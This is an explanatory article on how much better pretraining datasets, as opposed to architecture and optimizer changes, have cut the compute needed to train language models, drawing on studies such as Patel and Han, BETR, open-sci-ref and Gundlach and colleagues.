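If the compute multiplier is 12 and both models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 83 million parameters trained on 1.7 billion tokens of the 2025 dataset would match one with 289 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens of the 2019 dataset.

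The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, although it came later and took far more work to assemble. Patel and Han think this is because much of The Pile is biomedical papers, code, patents and legal opinions, and learning to predict those may help little with short English questions. OpenWebText's ordinary web pages are much closer to the test material. The Pile's exact multiplier is uncertain because its models did not reach the reference score within the budgets tested, so Patel and Han had to extrapolate its curve. They expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it is much bigger.

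Other comparisons also make The Pile look weak on tests of this kind, but they are harder to interpret. In a forum exchange titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one participant compared DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 with Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two 2023 families trained on The Pile. Gopher reached the same HellaSwag scores with about a tenth of the compute. The participant saw this as evidence of better training methods, since nothing in Gopher's published architecture seemed to explain it. Another replied that Gopher's private dataset contained 20 times as much text from books, and that the data could account for the whole gap. Comparing the finished models can't settle this, because they differ in both data and training, which Patel and Han's design can separate.

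The GPT-NeoX model recipe was also out of order at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where it did worse than GPT-2 after doing better at the four smaller budgets. It still had the lower loss on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, so the reversal may be noise in the benchmark scores.

The multiplier of 12 mainly measures how useful an average token is, and reflects almost none of the growth in dataset size. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, so Patel and Han's largest runs could probably use it without repeating any text. A slightly larger experiment would have run out of new text in the 2019 dataset but not in the later ones.

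The saving is also measured from a fairly strong starting point, since text selected by Reddit votes had roughly matched C4 in Raffel and colleagues' tests. It would have been larger if measured against a raw crawl.

### Comparing the gains from data and model recipes

Patel and Han summarize their result by saying that data contributed 3.24 times as much to compute efficiency as model improvements did. That number is 12.0 divided by 3.7. It means that changing the dataset saved 3.24 times as large a factor as changing the recipe, which isn't the same as contributing 3.24 times as much of the total progress. Multipliers combine by multiplication, so the usual way to divide up a total is with logarithms:

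ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.48 / 3.79 ≈ 66%.

By this measure, data supplied about two-thirds of the combined gain and model recipes about one-third, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. The ratio is the same in doublings, with 3.6 from data and 1.9 from model recipes.

The combined result complicates this split. If the two gains were independent in the sense of saving the same factor whatever the other did, using the 2025 dataset and the 2025 recipe together would have saved 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times the compute. The measured saving was only about 15. Measurement error alone is an unlikely explanation: if the three errors were independent, the shortfall would be about 2.3 standard deviations. (They are not fully independent, since the three estimates share some of the same runs.)

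Yet Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a formula in which each score is an overall average plus one number for the recipe and one for the dataset. It explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated with only one run per combination.

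Both results can be true because one is measured in benchmark points and the other in compute. If every curve rose by the same number of points for each doubling of compute, and the point gains added up, we could multiply the individual compute savings to get a combined saving of a factor of 44. But very small models score close to chance whatever they train on, so the curves probably start close together and spread apart as compute grows.

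A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose all the curves start from the same score at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the smallest budget, and rise in straight lines against the logarithm of compute. For the new dataset to match the old one's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP with a twelfth of the compute, its line must be 2.17 times as steep. The new recipe's line must be 1.40 times as steep. If the gains in points add exactly, the line for both together is 1 + 1.17 + 0.40 = 2.57 times as steep. It reaches the old score at 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a multiplier of 17. That is close to the measured 15, even though the example includes no interference between the new recipe and the new dataset.

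The credit each improvement gets therefore depends on which comes first. If both separate multipliers start from the 2019 recipe and dataset, changing the data first cuts compute by a factor of 12, and the new recipe then cuts it by only a further factor of 15/12, or 1.25. Changing the recipe first cuts compute by a factor of 3.7, and the new data then cuts it by a further factor of about 4. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek donations for projects, outlines a similar experiment and suggests a Shapley decomposition, which averages the contributions over both orders. Applied to Patel and Han's figures, this gives a factor of about 7 for data and 2.1 for model recipes, which multiply to 15. Data's share in logarithms is then 72%, a little higher than the simple calculation gives.

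A combined gain of 1.57 times a year is low compared with other estimates. Patel and Han contrast it with Anson Ho's estimate, at Epoch AI, that software progress in pretraining is 3 times a year, which compounds to 729 times over six years. However, Ho's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64, which includes 1.57. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

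Patel and Han also explain why their estimate may be too low. Some improvements help mainly in much larger runs or with longer contexts. Others, such as the lower-memory version of attention in Llama 3, reduce the resources needed to run a finished model but not the compute needed to train it. They held the tokenizer fixed, so their estimate also leaves out any gains from better tokenizers. They think the main achievement of model research was making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

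### Eight datasets with up to a trillion tokens

*open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) used much longer training runs to compare datasets. The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of eight datasets. They also trained the largest model on 1 trillion tokens from the best three. The biggest runs used about 10²² FLOP, a thousand times Patel and Han's maximum.

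The eight datasets were C4, The Pile, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline, the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, SlimPajama (a cleaned version of RedPajama), the English part of HPLT 2.0 (a large multilingual collection), and Common Corpus (a multilingual pool that its makers had not filtered for training). Nemotron-CC had the highest average score across 11 tests, followed by DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Common Corpus did worse than the filtered English datasets. The top datasets ranked in the same order at all four model sizes, and the gaps between them grew as the models got larger.

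This ranking matches the order expected from the datasets' own papers, which is reassuring because the project had no dataset of its own in the comparison. The sizes of the gaps require more careful interpretation. These scores are for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, and the averages in the last column are calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Tokens | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | All 11 tests | Other 9 tests |
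|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 26 | 19 | 55 | 61.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 26 | 20 | 56 | 63.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1 trillion | 24 | 19 | 57 | 65.2 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1 trillion | 50 | 62 | 66 | 67.9 |

On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, only the Nemotron-CC model did better than guessing. *open-sci-ref-0.01* attributes the model's MMLU score to the question-like text that a language model wrote for Nemotron-CC, which probably taught the Nemotron-CC model to handle multiple-choice questions. These two tests account for about three-quarters of its lead over DCLM-Baseline, which shrinks from about 8 points to 2.7 on the other nine tests. DCLM-Baseline scored higher on LAMBADA, 68 to 60.

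The paper gives no compute multipliers for these datasets, but FineWeb-Edu's two runs allow a rough conversion. Using 3.3 times as much compute raised its score on the nine tests by 2.0 points. At that rate, DCLM-Baseline's 1.4-point lead over FineWeb-Edu is worth about 2.4 times the compute, not far from the estimate of 3 times on DCLM's own tasks. Nemotron-CC's lead over DCLM-Baseline would be worth about 5 times the compute, but that figure is less reliable because it extrapolates beyond the gain between the two FineWeb-Edu runs. It may also be too high because the model's size is fixed. Extra tokens then bring diminishing returns, so a small difference in score translates into a large difference in compute.

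Nezhurina and colleagues caution against drawing trend lines through results like these. Many of their models are far from the compute-optimal balance of parameters and tokens, and the smallest trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter. They give the example of EuroLLM, a multilingual family whose scores rise steeply between its 1.7- and 9-billion-parameter models. The smaller model performed poorly for the compute it used, which makes the method look especially effective at large scale. Estimating a reliable multiplier would require many more runs, with tuning at each size.

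### Are the steps getting smaller?

The table below lists the multipliers for successive datasets, most of them converted from published scores. Multiplying rows together is valid only if their tests and amounts of compute were similar.

| Year | Dataset | Compared with | Compute multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | C4 | The same crawl, English pages only | 2–4 | Language-understanding tasks |
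| 2021 | The Pile | OpenWebText | Below 1 | Ten OLMES tests |
| 2023 | RefinedWeb | The Pile | 2.8–3.3 | Six common-sense and question-answering tasks |
| 2023 | RefinedWeb | C4 | 1.2–1.3 | The same six tasks |
| 2024 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | Perhaps 1.3 | Share of text removed by the new filters |
| 2024 | FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | About 9 on MMLU, below 1 on HellaSwag | Single tests |
| 2024 | DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb | Nearly 6 | 22 core tasks |
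| 2024 | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 2.4–3 | Nine open-sci-ref tests; 22 core tasks |
| 2024 | Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | DCLM-Baseline | About 5 | Nine open-sci-ref tests |
| 2025 | Ultra-FineWeb | OpenWebText | 12.0 | Ten OLMES tests |
| 2026 | Atlantic-CC's method | DCLM's or Nemotron-CC's pipeline | At most 4–16 | Largest reduction in bits per byte |

The gains from one dataset to the next show no sign of shrinking, and if anything, the larger ones came late. RefinedWeb was only slightly better than C4 despite coming four years later, and FineWeb was probably only slightly better than RefinedWeb. The bigger gains began in 2024 with trained classifiers, and rephrasing seems to have added another large one.

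Patel and Han's total fits this pattern. If OpenWebText and C4 were about equally good in 2019, the later rule-based datasets, up to FineWeb, improved on them by a factor of only about 1.6 (1.2 × 1.3). That would leave a factor of 7 or 8 for the classifiers that produced Ultra-FineWeb. This estimate is rough because it multiplies results from different tests, but it is similar to DCLM-Baseline's measured gain over RefinedWeb. The average of 1.51 times a year would then combine several slow years with one or two very fast ones, making it a poor guide to any particular year.

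It is much harder to tell whether the steps are growing. The developers of the later datasets had better benchmarks to test against and often chose their filters by benchmark score, so their datasets fit the tests more closely. Papers also tend to report comparisons that favor their own dataset. RefinedWeb's multiplier over The Pile is large partly because The Pile did so badly on these tasks, and BeyondWeb's multiplier of 7.7 over RedPajama also depends partly on a weak baseline.

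Random variation between runs can also hide a single year's improvement. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used three random seeds for each dataset and scored the models on OLMES, as Patel and Han did. For some datasets, the score on an individual test had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds. If each of ten tests had a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points for the ten-test average and about 0.9 points for the difference in that average between two runs. The Ultra-FineWeb paper reports a lead of 1.3 points over FineWeb-Edu on nine tests, which one pair of runs would not establish with much confidence.

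Small runs also sometimes rank datasets in the wrong order. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two datasets would produce the better model at about 1 billion parameters, and were right for about 80% of pairs. Training each small model took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than Patel and Han's largest runs, and training each larger model took about 50 times as much. The wrong predictions probably include many nearly tied pairs, so a gap as wide as that between OpenWebText and Ultra-FineWeb is much less likely to reverse than the gap between datasets from neighboring years.

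Patel and Han's factor of 12 excludes the two newest methods in the table. Their study did not test synthetic data, so it leaves out the gains from rephrasing in Nemotron-CC, and Atlantic-CC came out later. Adding both to the same experiment would show whether the fast progress of 2024 continued.

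## Do the gains hold on other tests and in larger training runs?

Patel and Han measured their twelvefold saving on ten easy tests, in runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and it may not hold outside those conditions. Developers often chose their filters by benchmark score, so the datasets may suit the benchmarks better than they suit other uses. Small runs also need so little text that even a very strict filter leaves enough, whereas a commercial run can use up everything the filter keeps.

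### Selecting text to match the tests

DCLM's developers tried several sets of good examples and kept the one that gave the best scores, which indirectly fits the dataset to its tests. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, researchers at Apple did this openly with BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking) to see how much scores would improve. They used an embedding model to compare about 14,000 benchmark questions with 10 million web documents, ranked the documents by similarity to each question, and scored each document by its best rank for any question. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top 10% of these documents and used it to keep the best-scoring tenth of the tokens in the whole pool.

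The researchers used BETR to target ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, using questions separate from those in the final tests. BETR's compute multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 when both methods selected from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb, and 2.5 when both selected from Nemotron-CC. The paper's headline figure of 2.1 is probably an average of the two. The gain varied widely between tests. BETR's multiplier over unfiltered Nemotron-CC was 10.4 on the easier ARC questions and 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

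The team also aimed BETR at 39 other tests, then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens of each selection from the RefinedWeb pool.

| Training text | The ten standard tests | The 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Selecting data to do well on the ten tests raised scores on them by 1.7 points compared with DCLM's filter, but lowered scores on the other 39 tests by 2.1 points. A developer who looked only at the ten tests would therefore report a multiplier of about 2 for the dataset, even though its multiplier on the other 39 is below 1.

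The 39 tests are not entirely neutral, because they come from the DCLM project's own suite, and its developers used part of that suite to choose their filter. The ten tests that were not among the targets provide a fairer check. On those ten, models trained on text aimed at the 39 scored 65.0, compared with 63.3 for unfiltered text and 66.5 for text aimed directly at the ten. So about half of the gain from direct targeting (1.7 of 3.2 points) could be achieved without targeting those ten tests.

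If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, halving a gain in points reduces the multiplier to its square root, from 12 to about 3.5. That discount is probably too large for the datasets Patel and Han compared, because the datasets' developers used benchmarks as a guide but mostly did not select pages that resembled benchmark questions.

Selecting training text for one benchmark can leave a model weak on others. In shorter runs of 140 billion tokens, text selected for HellaSwag gave a score of 61.5 on HellaSwag but 28.7 on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Text selected for MMLU gave 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU. Scores on the ten benchmarks not used as targets stayed flat as the team went from one target to five, then rose as it added more. This is a reason to trust a filter chosen using DCLM's 22 core tasks more than one chosen using eight or nine.

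### Leaked test questions

Datasets can also raise scores by containing the test questions. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) searched widely used open datasets, including DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu and several mathematics sets, for wording from two benchmarks. The search found matches for 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

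Text that overlaps with benchmarks is a tiny part of any dataset. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open model project Marin prepared the data for its latest large run. Marin dropped every document that shared a 13-word sequence with its benchmarks, which removed 13.66 billion of 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 0.05%.

Quality filters may increase the share of leaked test questions in training data. According to Common Crawl, a 2026 paper on the Gaperon models by Nathan Godey and colleagues shows that neural quality filters amplify this contamination. One likely reason is that pages of exam questions resemble the educational text that the filters are trained to prefer. If a filter keeps 10% of all pages but half of those with leaked questions, such pages become five times as common in the training data.

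Even so, removing leaks has made little difference to scores. In a BETR experiment, the average score was 62.5 before decontamination and 62.3 after. Selecting text by its similarity to the actual test questions gave 62.4, and selecting it by its similarity to separate training questions gave 62.3. DCLM's MMLU score rose slightly when its developers removed leaked questions.

These checks match exact wording, so they would miss a question that a language model had paraphrased. For this reason, the BETR team did not decontaminate Nemotron-CC. Leaks are unlikely to explain the gains from filtered web text, but researchers know less about their effect in rephrased datasets. The effect could also be larger in very large models, which memorize rare passages more easily.

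### Gains in predicting text

Better datasets also improve how well models predict text, so the gains don't come only from learning to handle multiple-choice questions. Liang's generative curation, for instance, lowered bits per byte. That measure improves gradually, so it also avoids the sudden jump in score that occurs when a model learns to answer with the letter of an option.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions by average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. With little training compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst loss of the six, so even simple filters helped models predict text from outside their training data. Reflection AI's gain of 1.35 times over DCLM's selection was also measured by loss on general web text.

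This evidence is less independent of curation than it looks, because all three of Mohri and colleagues' test texts are filtered or synthetic and resemble the output of a quality filter more than the raw web. Nait Saada and colleagues found that very strict filters can make models worse at predicting the good examples the classifier was trained on. The gains hold on more than one kind of measure, but a multiplier estimated from benchmarks is probably too high for text unlike the benchmarks.

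### How a strict filter runs out of text

Suppose a pool contains P tokens, a filter keeps a fraction k of them, and a model trains on D tokens. The model then passes over the filtered text

R = D / (kP)

times. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, so a filter that keeps 10% leaves 630 billion. A run of 138 billion tokens, like one of DCLM's larger set-ups, uses less than a quarter of that text and repeats nothing. A run of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.1's, passes over all of it about 24 times.

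| Share kept | Tokens left | Passes in a 138-billion-token run | Passes in a 1.4-trillion-token run | Passes in a 15-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 189 billion | 0.7 | 7.4 | 79 |
| 10% | 630 billion | 0.2 | 2.2 | 24 |
| 30% | 1.9 trillion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 6.3 trillion | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Many developers try to stay below about four passes over the same text, because returns start to diminish around that point. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), for instance, capped each source at four. To stay within that limit, a 15-trillion-token run on this pool would have to keep at least 60% of the text, while the smallest run in the table could keep less than 1%. An experiment that small therefore can't detect the main drawback of a strict filter, which is that larger runs have to repeat the remaining text too many times.

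Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute passes over the same text ten times as often. Repetition is often greater in practice, because developers train smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends so that the models need less compute to run after training.

The supply of new text grows slowly. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text, and DCLM's pool already holds 240 trillion. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 768 million pages from URLs that no earlier crawl had visited. If these pages average 1,350 tokens, like the documents Marin collected, they contain about 1 trillion tokens. A pipeline as strict as DCLM's, which kept 1.4% of pages, would keep about 15 billion of those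 tokens, a thousandth of what a 15-trillion-token training run needs.

Developers can increase the supply by rephrasing pages or by recovering more text from the same crawl, as Atlantic-CC does. They could keep only the best 22% of Atlantic-CC's 17.1 trillion tokens and still complete the same run in just four passes.

### Repeating the best text

Repeating data harms training, but the harm can be smaller than the benefit of better text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with the version of RefinedWeb it came from, which is ten times larger. For the same total number of training tokens, it compared training once on RefinedWeb with training several times on a smaller amount of DCLM-Baseline.

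The result depended on weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters slightly toward zero at every training step and so makes memorizing harder. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, using about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. The scores below are for DCLM-Baseline on DCLM's 22 core tasks.

| Passes | Different tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
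| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the usual weight decay, ten passes lowered the score by 6.1 points. Doubling the weight decay reduced the drop to 2.7 points, and the model then did better than one trained on a single pass over RefinedWeb. In DCLM's experiments, doubling compute added about 2.7 points, roughly as much as the classifier did. Under this recipe, strict filtering may therefore stop helping at around ten passes. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, many passes over DCLM-Baseline will do worse than a few over RefinedWeb.

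The limit isn't fixed, because training methods for repeated data are still improving. In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied what to do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. Adding passes and parameters without other changes made the models overfit, meaning that they got better at predicting their training text but worse at predicting new text. With the best weight decay, which was 30 times the usual value, the loss kept falling as the models grew. A filter that seems too strict with ordinary training methods may therefore be acceptable with better ones.

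Duplicates in a dataset add hidden repetition. Fang and colleagues drew two 138-billion-token samples from DCLM-Baseline and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each. The first was a uniform random sample, which contains few duplicates because it takes only about one document in 28. For the second, they kept or dropped each group of duplicates as a whole, so the sample was as repetitive as the full dataset. The model trained on the random sample scored 44.4, and the other scored 34.1.

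Most comparisons of datasets use random samples like the first one, so they miss the repetition in a run on the whole dataset. The damage in a full run might be smaller than 10 points, since the whole dataset contains far more distinct text than the second sample. But some of DCLM-Baseline's measured quality clearly depends on training on only a small part of it.

### Looser filters for larger runs

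Goyal and colleagues argued that curation must depend on the compute budget, based on experiments with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. In those experiments, looser filters worked better with larger budgets.

The BETR team found the same pattern in language models, and without any repetition. They trained models on the best 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC, as ranked by BETR. Keeping 3% was best below about 10²¹ FLOP and keeping 10% was best around 10²² FLOP. Their fitted curves predict that 30% becomes best beyond 10²³. They summarize the trend as

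F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage to keep and C is the training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the best percentage by a factor of about 1.8. A larger model can apparently learn from varied text that a small one makes little use of, so scarcity is not the only reason to loosen a filter.

Reflection AI's best filter also became looser as its training runs grew. For a run with the compute of Reflection's Beam model, BETR's formula gives a keep rate of 54%, not far from the 45% of English web tokens that Reflection kept. The match may be partly luck, because the two teams used different data pools and classifiers, and Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, while the formula assumes a compute-optimal ratio.

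That difference in balance affects the result. When the BETR team kept the model's size fixed and trained on more tokens, the best filter became less strict much more slowly. Fang and colleagues likewise found that repeated DCLM-Baseline held up better when models trained on more tokens per parameter. Training a small model for a long time uses up the best text sooner, but the model also benefits more from having it.

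A training run that uses a looser filter can still sample some documents more often than others. Marin sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then used about a thousand small runs to estimate how often to sample each group. Held explains that some documents are worth repeating many times, while others are of fairly low quality but still useful. However, small runs may give too much weight to the best groups, for the same reason that they favor strict filters.

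Some text that a single quality score rejects is also useful for particular purposes. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes sorting web pages by several properties instead of one. Models trained on middle-ranked text selected for timeliness alone did better on reasoning and coding tests than models trained on unselected top-ranked text. With combined filters, the lead over top-ranked text reached 10.9% on a mathematics test and 13.7% on coding. So developers who know what they want a model to do can enlarge the supply of training text without simply admitting worse pages.

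### Whether large models need filters at all

In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han suggest that their own result may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so developers must be careful about what it learns, but a large model has more and may separate the useful text from the rest during training. They also argue that strict filtering would force developers to train frontier models on the same text dozens of times, which would do more harm than training on a larger, worse dataset.

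Mohri and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of the argument about capacity. They consider a linear model that can represent at most r independent patterns, trained on data containing ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ. The lowest error it can reach is

σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise.

A model with r smaller than ρ must leave out the weakest patterns. If junk is common, junk patterns may displace rarer useful ones. Once r reaches ρ, the model can represent every pattern, so the junk does no harm.

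Their experiments with real text matched this prediction. They took a random 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool and made five filtered versions, each with a different filter, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models of many sizes until performance stopped improving or they reached their compute limit. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, it seemed unlikely ever to beat most of them.

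The larger models even benefited from web documents whose words the researchers had put in random order. Adding these documents made the 15-million-parameter model worse however long it trained. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", so a model with enough capacity can learn something from it.

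But these results concern the best performance a model can ever reach, while a compute multiplier concerns how much compute it takes to reach a given performance. Extra capacity keeps junk text from harming a model, but a junk token still takes as much compute as a useful one. While good text remains, training a large model on junk therefore gains little for the compute used.

The filtered datasets in this experiment were also extremely small. Keeping 2.1% of 670 million tokens leaves about 14 million, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times. Training on unfiltered text gave better results after models had little left to learn from the filtered text. This took longer with larger pools. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens to outperform one trained on text from RefinedWeb's filter, three passes over 2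 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion.

Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens. They estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb's filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give for the largest current pretraining runs. The estimate is very uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool they tested. It still suggests that basic cleaning will keep saving compute for some time.

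BETR's formula seems to conflict with this, since it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest current runs. But the studies define "unfiltered" differently. In BETR, it means all of Nemotron-CC, which other filters have already cleared of junk and duplicates, while Mohri and colleagues use it for the raw crawl. Both can be roughly right if strict selection among decent pages stops helping at a much smaller training scale than removing menus, gibberish and repeated lines does.

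### From small runs to the largest ones

The BETR team's runs with 7-billion-parameter models are among the largest that vary only the training text. After 140 billion tokens, the models averaged 56.0 on the ten standard tests with unfiltered text from the RefinedWeb pool and 62.3 with BETR's selection. After 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the averages were 63.3 and 66.5. The gap fell from 6.3 points to 3.2, which looks like a loss of half the benefit.

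The benefit hardly changed when measured in compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, training on the unfiltered text takes 7.3 times as much compute as training on BETR's selection to reach 62.3, and 5.8 times as much to reach 63.3. Both curves probably flatten as training continues, which would bring the two estimates closer together. Gains in points shrink at this stage mainly because it is hard to raise scores further with any dataset.

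Other large comparisons also show no clear decline in the gains. BETR stays ahead of the existing filters on the team's fitted curves from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, and in the open-sci-ref runs the gaps between the best datasets grew with model size. Neither result shows what happens when text is scarce, because both projects had enough to avoid heavy repetition. A trend fitted to such runs may also fail once repetition begins. *InfoLaw* (2026) shows that conventional scaling laws work well without repetition but fail when developers repeat text and select it by quality.

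The multiplier for strict selection therefore probably holds up to around 10²³ FLOP and then shrinks, because larger models gain more from varied text and the best pages run out. The multiplier for extraction, rule-based cleaning and removing mass duplicates should hold for much larger training runs.

For whole datasets, the saving could instead grow with scale. A 15-trillion-token run would repeat OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens almost 1,700 times, but Ultra-FineWeb's 1 trillion only 15 times. At that length, a model trained on OpenWebText might never match one trained on Ultra-FineWeb, regardless of page quality. Patel and Han's figure of 12 doesn't include this advantage of a larger dataset.

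Several groups using different data and methods found that larger runs favor looser filters, so the evidence for this is fairly strong. The point at which strict selection stops saving compute is much less certain. The largest current pretraining runs use about 8,000 times as much compute as the BETR team's longest run, and no public experiment has compared these datasets near that scale.

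## How much did architecture and optimizer research yield over the same years?

In Patel and Han's small runs, switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, compared with 12.0 for the data. In other experiments, most individual changes to the recipe cut compute by less than a factor of 2. The big exception is the mixture-of-experts design, which Patel and Han did not test. It cuts compute by a factor of about seven in large runs. The most valuable change, the Transformer architecture, dates from 2017, before any of the datasets.

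### Testing the changes one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Each run used about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 as much as Patel and Han's largest run.

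| Modern component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each block of the network | Normalizing them after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.7–1.9 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
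| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains from normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule gives a combined gain of about 3.5 times. But when Gundlach and colleagues put all four old components back together, their "Retro Transformer" needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern model than it did in older models because the parts around it no longer suit it. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

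The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is closer to Patel and Han's 3.7. Other differences between the two studies could explain the remaining gap. Patel and Han scored benchmarks instead of loss, trained larger models, and included further changes such as better initial settings. Their models also had a context length of 2,048 tokens, compared with 128 for Gundlach's, and rotary encoding probably helps more with long passages.

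### How one invention can look like yearly progress

These small gains fall far short of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another. To match the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match the lower loss that a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much.

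The gap widens because the two loss curves have different exponents. Both fit the form

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

with α about 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a multiplier that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or roughly C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute thus makes the Transformer look another 2.4 times more efficient than the LSTM.

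Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains how estimates of algorithmic progress can rise without new inventions when an algorithm's advantage grows with scale. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If researchers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then invent nothing for seven years, while their training runs keep growing, a comparison with LSTMs still shows a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years.

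Compute in leading training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this growth alone would raise the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM by about 63% a year. Over six years that compounds to a factor of 19, which is more than the data gain that Patel and Han found. A comparison that used the Transformers of 2019 as its baseline would show no progress.

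A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that the earlier estimate did not necessarily make this mistake, since it used models trained at many scales after 2018. The reader argued that if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistics should have shown it, but conceded that compute and date are so closely correlated in that data that their effects are hard to separate.

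For 2017 to 2025, the MIT team's first version put the total gain over LSTMs at a factor of 21,400. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 846 and a correction to how developers choose model sizes contributed nearly 10, leaving less than a factor of 3 for everything else they counted. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP the total falls from 21,400 to 155, and the Transformer still accounts for most of it.

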